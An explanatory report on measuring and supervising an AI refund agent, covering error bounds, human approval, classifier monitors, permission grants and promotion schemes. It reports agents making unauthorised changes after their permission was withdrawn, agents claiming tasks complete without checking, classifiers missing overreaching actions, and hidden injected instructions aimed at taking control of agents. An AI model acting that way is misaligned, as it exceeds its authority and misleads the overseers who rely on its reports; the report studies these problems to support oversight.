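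It therefore helps to calculate a review's value from the best guess as well as the upper limit. After 300 clean refunds, a good review is worth about $1.50 at the best guess of 0.3%, which is less than it costs, and $4.50 at the upper limit. It may be sensible to keep reviewing in case the agent is worse than it looks, but the shop should know that, at the best guess, this insurance costs about 50 cents a refund.

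Money is also a poor measure of some harms. If the agent sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner, no amount of compensation would match the harm, and the customer never agreed to the risk. The rule also uses averages, so one loss of $500,000 counts the same as a thousand losses of $500, even if the large one would close the business. The shop needs separate limits for such cases, regardless of the result of the calculation.

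### What an old record is worth after a change

A track record, like a test result, applies to one version of the whole system, including its model, prompt and tools. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the same version of the software that the safety claim covers. A one-line change to the refund instructions could alter how the agent handles every case, and a model supplier may update the model without the shop asking. The shop should record the version with each case so that it knows which cases still count as evidence.

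A system's old record is still useful after a small change, but it is weaker evidence than people tend to expect. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it was as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor had strong reasons to think the old version met its target but knows only that the new one is probably no worse.

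A change of setting has a similar effect. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) worked through an example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In that example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, so the shop can't apply it to its own cases. But after a change of model, the shop could replay its old cases, use the results to judge whether the new version is worse, and then collect fewer new live cases.

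The overall 1% limit applies only to the same mix of cases, even if the agent hasn't changed. If only ten of the 300 refunds were for furniture, the upper limit on the error rate for furniture is 26%. If the shop starts selling phones next month, the agent will have no record with phones.

Detailed records make such changes easier to handle. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record failures but not their type, such as a false alarm or a missed danger. They found that assessors using such logs could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to be cautious. The shop should record whether each of the agent's errors was a bad claim paid or a good one refused. If fraud attempts double before Christmas, the number of bad claims paid will matter much more than the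 total number of errors.

### Errors that come together

The 3/n formula counts every case as independent evidence. Suppose the 300 refunds came from 30 faulty products, with ten nearly identical complaints about each, and the agent always treats such complaints alike. Then the shop has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%. In practice the agent will vary somewhat, so the right limit lies between 1% and 9.5%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative Bayesian approach to results that depend on each other.

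Within a single long task, each step an agent takes also depends on what came before, which breaks the independence that standard statistical bounds require (*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, 2026). An agent that misreads a complaint at the start may then make five related mistakes. The shop should count that conversation as one case, not as a series of separate steps.

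Checks can fail together as well. If one AI model proposes refunds and a copy of it reviews them, a complaint that misleads one will probably mislead the other. If each is wrong 1% of the time, both will then be wrong far more often than the 0.01% given by multiplying their error rates. Littlewood and Strigini described the same effect in programs written by different teams, which tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

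### Records shaped by reviewers and attackers

Reviewers can make an agent look better than it is. Taneja and Weber point out that if a system counts only the actions people approved, the record may be clean because reviewers rejected the agent's mistakes, which nobody will do once the agent acts alone. They say they know of no way to correct for this from the approval record alone. The shop can avoid the problem by counting rejected proposals as well as approved ones, or by using the agent's decisions from shadow mode.

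Attackers can make the agent's record look safer than it is, because they choose their cases. If one complaint in a million contains wording that fools the agent, 300 ordinary complaints will almost certainly not include it, but a fraudster who discovers the wording will use it every time. More correctly handled complaints from honest customers would not help, so the shop has to have its own testers attack the agent and limit how much it can lose.

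How much a fraudster gains from persistence depends on what they lose when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. In its example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The paper then calculates how many more attempts at individual steps the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. With 97.5% confidence, that number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

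The same reasoning suggests that the shop should cancel a customer's identity check when it refuses them a refund. Otherwise, a fraudster who passes the check can keep that status and work on one obstacle at a time, instead of having to get past all of them in one run.

### Checking until the record looks good

Suppose the shop requires 300 refunds in a row without a serious error, and restarts the count after each one. An agent that makes a serious error on 1% of refunds has only a 5% chance of passing a single test of 300 refunds. But if the shop keeps going until it sees 300 in a row, the same agent is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,940 refunds on average.

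Taneja and Weber's scheme has this weakness because it also resets the count after a rejection. They calculate that an agent that fails 5% of the time, the highest rate the organisation can tolerate, needs 392 approvals on average to reach 59 clean ones in a row and be given autonomy.

Ending a trial on the day the error rate dips below the target is a less obvious version of the same mistake, as is extending a trial because an error appeared near the end. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when people can look at the data and stop at any time.

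A sequential test allows the shop to look after every refund. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the idea as a bet against the claim that the tester hopes to disprove. Here, the claim is that the agent's serious error rate is at least 1%. The shop starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the true rate is 0.1%. Each result multiplies its money by the probability of that result at a 0.1% rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate:

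- A clean refund multiplies the money by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009.
- A serious error multiplies it by 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1.

If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.1, which equals 1 apart from rounding, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, the shop loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The shop can therefore check its total as often as it likes and accept the agent once the total reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an agent whose error rate is 1% or more.

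An agent with no errors reaches $20 after 332 refunds, compared with 299 in a fixed test. One serious error cuts the money to a tenth and raises the total to 587 refunds, compared with 473 in a fixed test that allowed for one error from the start. This test needs more cases because it lets people check the results at any time. According to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), companies already use tests of this kind to decide whether to release software.

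Testing many kinds of action also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the shop tests 100 kinds whose error rates are all right at the limit, about five will pass a 5% test by chance. To keep the chance of even one wrong acceptance below 5%, the shop can require $2,000 for each kind, which takes 840 clean cases.

The bet accounts only for the shop checking its results repeatedly. If the supplier changes the model after 250 refunds, the shop has to start the bet again from $1.

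## Human approval as the middle stage

Human approval comes between the stage where an agent only recommends an action and the stage where it acts alone. At the recommendation stage, an online shop employee who agrees with a refund still has to open the order and issue the payment, and may notice while doing so that the customer already had a refund last week. Under approval, the agent prepares the payment and the employee only has to click a button. This saves time but removes a check that came with doing the work by hand.

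Human approval lets an organization see how the agent carries out real actions while a person can still stop the wrong ones. It fails if people accept proposals without judging them, and experiments published in 2026 show that people often do this. How often depends heavily on the task and on how the software presents the request.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to check each action an agent proposes. An employee who takes two minutes to compare a refund with the order and the customer's history can review 30 refunds an hour. If the agent proposes 200 an hour, the employee has 18 seconds for each. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken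 half the working week.

The request also has to contain the right information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. (Some reports involved both problems.) Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such requests. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone. A good request at the shop would show the order, earlier refunds and the account that will receive the money, all taken from the shop's own records, because the agent's summary may contain the same mistake as its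 proposal.

Information is of little use to someone who can't evaluate it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying data science skills used the same agent on a real company's hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and finished less as a result.

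Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. An employee whose bonus depends on closing 40 complaints an hour loses money by stopping to question one. Refusing should also have a lasting effect. Salerno and colleagues want software to distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. If the agent accepts a blurry photo as proof of damage, an employee who can only refuse that one refund will see the same mistake in the next complaint.

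### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. In manual mode, it asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews the actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports an experiment comparing the two kinds of review.

A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

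Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most likely explanation for the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

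The published totals also show how far the two checks overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but 5% of those it allowed, so people and software tended to miss the same ones. A company therefore can't assume a tired reviewer will catch what its software misses.

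Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own code and would not have been harmed by a bad command, so they may have read less carefully than people protecting their own files. However, they knew they were under evaluation, which should have made them more careful. The announcement also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

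In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of single actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. But plans may also give users more reasons to reject them, since a user can dislike a plan that is safe.

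Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier.

People reviewed actions much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately stopped 142 of 238 such actions, or 60%. In the group where a model reviewed each action, about 54% were stopped.

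Yan's participants answered 18 plain-language requests and should have refused more than a third of them, while Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command in a long run of technical requests. Yan's participants also had less reason to refuse, since an action that nobody requested can still be welcome. The 13.6% is a reasonable warning about rare dangers in a long queue, but it isn't a good estimate of the catch rate for the shop's own staff.

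### Replacing the reviewer with a second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how the classifier works. Harmless steps such as reading files skip it. For other steps, the classifier sees the user's instructions and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead it. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

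On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Treating a request to tidy up as consent to a permanent deletion would be an error of this kind.

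The 17% missed in March and the 11% missed in August come from different tests, so they don't show that the classifier improved. How the classifier compares with people also depends on how carefully those people review. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Its August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual mode for sensitive work.

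A second model doesn't get tired and can review every action without slowing the work much. But it has no information about what the user wanted beyond what the user wrote, and most of the examined misses came from that gap. It also can't be held responsible for the outcome, and it may rely on the wrong things. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether an AI model that looks for security flaws in code relies too much on another program's assurances, much as people rely too much on AI.

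For the shop, a classifier that checks for dangerous actions could replace only part of human approval. It could block a payment to an account that the customer has never used, but it couldn't decide whether a regular customer with a scratched mug should get a full refund. That depends on the shop's policy and how much it is willing to spend on goodwill.

The shop would also have to test the classifier as thoroughly as the agent, and good results can be hard to interpret. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested Claude Code with 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions tried to take control of the agent, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% without auto mode, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The ten runs of a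 scenario also aren't independent. If each scenario counts once, zero successes is consistent with a success rate of up to about 4%.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. Willison points to the 11% that the classifier missed, asks for more independent confirmation, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The shop's $1,000 daily limit works the same way, because it holds even when both the agent and its reviewer are wrong.

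### Experts also defer

Automation bias also affects professionals working in their own field, not just paid testers, who might be unusually careless because they have nothing at stake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions that they wrongly believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In practice, doctors might stop trusting a tool that is wrong 30% of the time.

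In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, saw a working AI system's answers with their sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

Despite the overall gain, some physicians gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Those who thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random, so some of the wrong answers may have been harder to reject regardless of their sources. Still, a shop that adds citations to its approval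 requests should check whether they help staff spot errors or only make every proposal look sound.

Deference is harder to notice where no answer is clearly right. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative using Claude Code. The analysts made four decisions about method, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would honestly argue for. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant no influence. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

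Either option was reasonable here, so following the agent was not a mistake. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent also seems to have improved the work. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. A reviewer's account of a decision may not reveal how much the agent shaped it, which is a problem for approval. If the agent slightly favours refusing refunds to new customers, staff may come to do the same and believe the policy is theirs.

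Help from an agent can also make reviewers more accurate. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. Analysts who used it were 77% more accurate than a control group. They were also more efficient, partly because the agent ordered the emails in a way that directed their attention but left the decision to them. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, but the result fits the gains in the medical study. Reviewers can be more accurate on average and still show automation bias if the agent is usually right. The shop therefore needs to know how often its staff refuse a wrong proposal, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

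### Whether reviewing agents makes people worse at it

The decline from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents also does lasting damage to the skills supervision requires. They build on an idea that Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when they have to step in. A shop employee who has only approved refunds for a year may have forgotten how to spot a forged receipt, and a new employee may never learn how.

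The paper also describes a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI models, and they may count an approval as a success. If tired reviewers accept whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to accept without thinking.

The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on research into older kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own work and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. It doesn't include an experiment that follows people over months of reviewing agents.

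They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long task, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. That is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. This reply has more support, and it is consistent with what Chanda and colleagues found about citations. A third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules require oversight anyway.

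Their proposed remedies include:

- **Making people think first.** Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Saving attention for real decisions.** Software checks whatever needs no judgement and groups related actions so that people can review them together.
- **Watching for decline.** The organisation tracks whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, plants known errors and audits old decisions.
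- **Keeping skills alive.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- **Limiting fatigue.** Reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- **Choosing the right reviewers.** They have the necessary expertise, gain nothing from an approval and have no targets that punish careful work.

*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their own answers first and still gave up correct ones. An employee who decides every refund independently also does most of the work that the agent was supposed to save. The shop could require employees to decide first only for large refunds and a small share of the others.

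Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people will adjust to whatever it measures. If the shop sets a minimum review time, some staff will just wait before they click. Breaks, rotation and unaided work are safer because they don't rely on the judgement of someone who is already tired. Unaided work would also give the shop fresh human decisions to compare with the agent's.

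### Alternatives to approving every step

An organisation can ask people to approve whole plans. Suppose a batch of kettles is faulty and the agent proposes to refund 60 customers $45 each. An employee who sees the plan can ask whether the shop should spend $2,700 and whether the kettles are faulty. An employee who sees 60 separate requests would easily miss both questions. However, a plan only describes what the agent intends to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions. The shop's software would therefore have to limit payments to the customers and amounts in the plan and stop the agent if it departs from them.

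Long plans may also need a pause for approval partway through. Salerno and colleagues describe a 48-person experiment in which participants preferred confirming a task at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end. That preference doesn't prove that people review better this way, but an employee who checks the first five kettle refunds can stop a mistake before it affects the other 55.

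Another option is to ask only about costly or irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers with limited attention to show that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about less. The reasoning is simple:

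share of errors stopped = share that reaches a person × share that the person refuses

In an invented example, the shop's agent makes 200 proposals a day, and a filter sends 20 of them to an employee, including 80% of the serious errors. If the employee refuses 60% of the serious errors in this short queue, the shop stops 48% of all serious errors. If the employee had to read all 200 proposals and refused only 10% of the serious errors, the shop would stop 10%. But if the shorter queue didn't make the employee more careful, the refusal rate would stay at 10% and the shop would stop only 8% with the filter.

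In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of overreaching actions the group stopped was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved actions one by one. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and someone had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. For actions that should never happen, such as sending a refund to an unverified account, the shop should use "never".

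Software shouldn't create such rules on its own from people's approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An employee who has accepted 50 refunds in a row has not necessarily decided that the agent can pay the 51st without approval.

For small, frequent actions, the shop could let the agent act and check a random sample afterwards. The reviewer then has time to look carefully and can decide each case without seeing the agent's decision. A random sample also includes errors that a filter would wrongly rate as safe. But sampling prevents few errors. If the agent pays 100 refunds a day with a serious error rate of 1%, and staff check 10% of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one serious error within 30 days is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. By then the agent will have made about 30 such errors, which would cost $15,000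 at $500 each. Sampling therefore suits actions whose errors do little harm if found late, and would be a poor way to supervise refunds of $5,000.

Planted errors can be used to measure how well any of these arrangements works. Anthropic's experiment did this with one planted command per person. The shop could mix 50 wrong refunds into a month of real proposals and have software block those payments even if an employee approves them. If staff refuse 40 of them, the catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 66% to 90%. The planted cases have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because even tired staff will catch an obvious error such as a million-dollar refund. They also shouldn't be so common that staff become unusually alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as the signal for a break, a change of task or more training.

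Knowing the catch rate also makes the approval record better evidence about the agent. Suppose staff refused 12 seriously wrong refunds among 1,000 real proposals. If they catch 80% of such errors, the agent probably made about 15, and staff approved about three of them.

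## Extending an agent's permissions and taking them back

Suppose the online shop is satisfied with its agent's record on small refunds and wants to let it pay them without approval. The shop has to decide what the agent may do and how to take the permission back if the agent gets worse. Several published schemes set rules for these decisions, in which an agent's work is scored and the agent is promoted slowly and demoted quickly. But the scores mostly measure whether the work runs smoothly, and there is very little evidence about how the schemes perform in real organisations.

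### Writing the grant down

A grant of autonomy should be a written decision about one kind of action. The shop's might look like this:

| Part of the grant | Small refunds |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay a refund for a damaged item without prior approval |
| Data | The order and refund history of the customer who complained |
| Amount and rate | Under $50 each and at most $1,000 a day in total |
| Agent | The model, instructions and tools that the shop tested |
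| Who answers for it | The head of customer service |
| Expiry | 90 days |
| What ends it early | Two serious errors in 300 refunds, an attempt to pay an unverified account, a change of model, or a failure of the monitoring |
| Level after withdrawal | A person approves each refund |

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, divide a grant into a fixed ceiling, the agent's current authority, and a list of changes that leave the grant valid. The shop could set the ceiling at $50 a refund and $1,000 a day but start the agent at $20 and $300. Good results can move the agent towards the ceiling, but only a new decision by a person can raise the ceiling. An agent often produces the evidence of its own performance, such as test results and task histories. If that evidence could raise the ceiling, an agent influenced by an attacker could help justify a higher ceiling for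 itself.

An expiry date makes someone review a permission again. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national agencies published by the Australian Signals Directorate, describes a fictional purchasing agent whose owners review its broad permissions only when they install it. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The guidance says agents should never change their own privileges. If one agent passes authority to another, the transfer should have an expiry timer and a record of who granted what. Short expiry dates on every permission would be tedious, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse.

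### Enforcing limits outside the agent

An instruction never to refund more than $50 works only if the agent follows it, and a hidden instruction in a complaint might cause the agent to ignore the limit. Payment software that rejects larger refunds enforces the limit even if the agent tries to exceed it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent can't misuse a password or other credential that it never received, however capable it becomes.

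Agents also tend to carry on after their permission is withdrawn. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a support ticket. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed, and the agent was notified in only some runs.

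| Model | Unauthorised changes without a notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

(The fifth model, Claude Fable 5, showed the same pattern, but its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests.)

In 22 of the 36 cases, the agents had no way to discover that their permission had changed, so the middle column does not measure disobedience. In the other 14, GPT still went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine. Most of Qwen's failures in the last column happened because it sent the change before the notice could arrive. When the software that made the change checked the permission itself, no unauthorised change went through, whatever the agent did.

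*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested 112 scripted operations that relied on outdated permission. Checking permission once, at the start, stopped none of them, while checking again before each sensitive operation stopped them all. If the head of customer service withdraws the grant while 40 refunds are waiting in an overnight queue, the payment software will still pay all 40 unless it checks the grant again before sending each one.

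### Promotion by correction rate

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out an unusually explicit rule for promotion. (They also devised the scheme, discussed earlier, that counts clean approvals in a row.) An agent holds a separate level for each skill, so the shop's agent could pay small refunds alone while people still approve its replies to customers. Each skill goes through four stages:

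- **Observation.** The agent studies how people do the work and produces nothing.
- **Sandbox.** The agent writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them.
- **Draft.** The agent prepares outputs for use, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect.
- **Autonomous.** The agent acts alone while software monitors it, and people step in only for exceptions.

A person decides when the observation period is over, after a set number of sessions. Each later promotion has to satisfy this rule:

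promote if ρ(now) < ρ(three batches ago) and ρ(now) ≤ limit and q ≥ p and H = 1

Here ρ is the share of outputs in a batch that people corrected, *q* is the share that a quality scorer rates as acceptable, and *p* is the minimum value of *q*. An organisation without a validated scorer leaves out the condition on *q*. *H* is 1 only if a person has authorised the promotion and the system has recorded the authorisation, so the agent can't promote itself.

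Suppose the shop uses batches of 50 refund proposals, a correction limit of 5% and a minimum *q* of 90%. Staff correct six proposals in the first batch, then four, then five, then two. The correction rate has fallen from 12% three batches earlier to 4%, which is below the limit. The scorer accepts 47 of the latest 50 proposals, or 94%, which is above the minimum. The agent therefore qualifies, and it moves up if the head of customer service signs.

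Under this rule, an agent that never needs a correction can't be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Luck also matters because the batches are small. An agent whose true correction rate stays at 4% would still appear to have improved in about 40% of such comparisons. Two corrections in 50 are consistent with a true rate as high as 12%.

A falling correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped reading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend monitoring the reviewers and planting occasional errors. The problem gets worse after promotion, because people then handle only exceptions and will make few corrections even if the agent is doing badly. The scheme automatically demotes a skill if its correction rate rises too far or if the work becomes too unlike what the agent has seen before, but the correction-rate trigger would work only if the shop kept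 checking a random sample.

Nobody has yet shown that the scheme promotes the right agents, and the pilot didn't test promotion or demotion on real work. It used one collection of professional material and 40 to 60 prompts per test, and an AI model scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had turned the material into guidance on the professional's methods and style. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed and recovered when the system switched to another way of producing answers. This suggests that the software can detect and correct some loss of quality, at least as measured by the AI model's scores.

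### Promotion by checked work

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose a different standard for coding agents: whether independent evidence supports the agent's claim to have finished. They analysed 45 real sessions from Khan's computer. After correcting for classifier errors, they estimated that 23.4% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit, with a plausible range of 17.1% to 35.7%. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked complete after editing, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim.

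They propose five levels, each with its own evidence gate:

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest code | None |
| 1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unchecked work |
| 2 | Edit without approval of each step | The agent's claims are verified or flagged, unchecked work is below a target, and no credentials leak |
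| 3 | Run several agents that build on each other's work | A traceable history for every handover, and at least 95% of completion claims verified on a set of test tasks |
| 4 | Merge and release code unattended | Signed records of origin, tests of the results, a replayable log and automatic withdrawal if performance falls |

In the 45 sessions, 42.2% of completion claims were backed by a check, far below the 95% proposed for level 3. The gates are still proposals, and figures from one developer using one product are weak evidence about other teams.

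The Soei measure comes closer to measuring harm avoided than a correction rate does, because unchecked code is a common way for faults to reach users. But it still doesn't measure harm. "Verified" currently means only that a check ran, even if the check failed or just loaded the changed code to see whether it starts. An agent could therefore improve its score by running a trivial check after every edit. The improvements that Khan and K S list as still needed include recording whether checks pass and building a set of tasks with hidden tests.

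### Promotion by trust score

The cloud company Amazon Web Services has published a design for a system that scores agents continuously, in AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. It is a vendor's description of what customers could build with its products and reports no results. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of it, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. The score then determines one of four tiers:

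| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| T2 | 41–70 | Write as well, with human approval of high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with people reviewing anomalies |
| T4 | 91–100 | Full access, with audits afterwards |

To enter a tier, an agent must keep its score more than five points above the tier's lower boundary for the whole 50-action window. It leaves the tier when its score falls to the boundary itself, so small fluctuations don't keep moving it up and down. The system demotes an agent immediately if it detects an injected instruction or if the agent's safety score falls below a separate minimum.

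The minimum safety score matters because the weighted average can hide a safety problem. An agent with perfect marks for everything else needs a safety score of only 80 to reach the 96 required for T4. The design also lowers the safety score when staff reject proposals, so an agent can score at most 80 on safety if they reject one in five. An operator who wants to keep such an agent out of T4 has to set the minimum above 80.

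Efficiency and consistency, which make up over a third of the score, measure how smoothly the agent runs. The safety component checks whether the agent stayed within its boundaries and used permitted tools. This is closer to measuring harm avoided, but it doesn't weigh errors by how much harm they cause. AWS also plants test cases in live traffic and checks which tools the agent calls. This is better evidence than staff approval because AWS knows the right behaviour in advance.

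*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, relies more openly on approval. Before an agent may act and notify people afterwards, it must spend at least four weeks making recommendations and have more than 95% of them accepted. That target is easier to reach if tired reviewers approve almost everything. The framework adds other useful conditions, including security tests, no critical incidents and sign-off by named people. Its one practical example is a healthcare IT team whose agent passed the 95% mark, but it doesn't show what happened once the agent acted alone.

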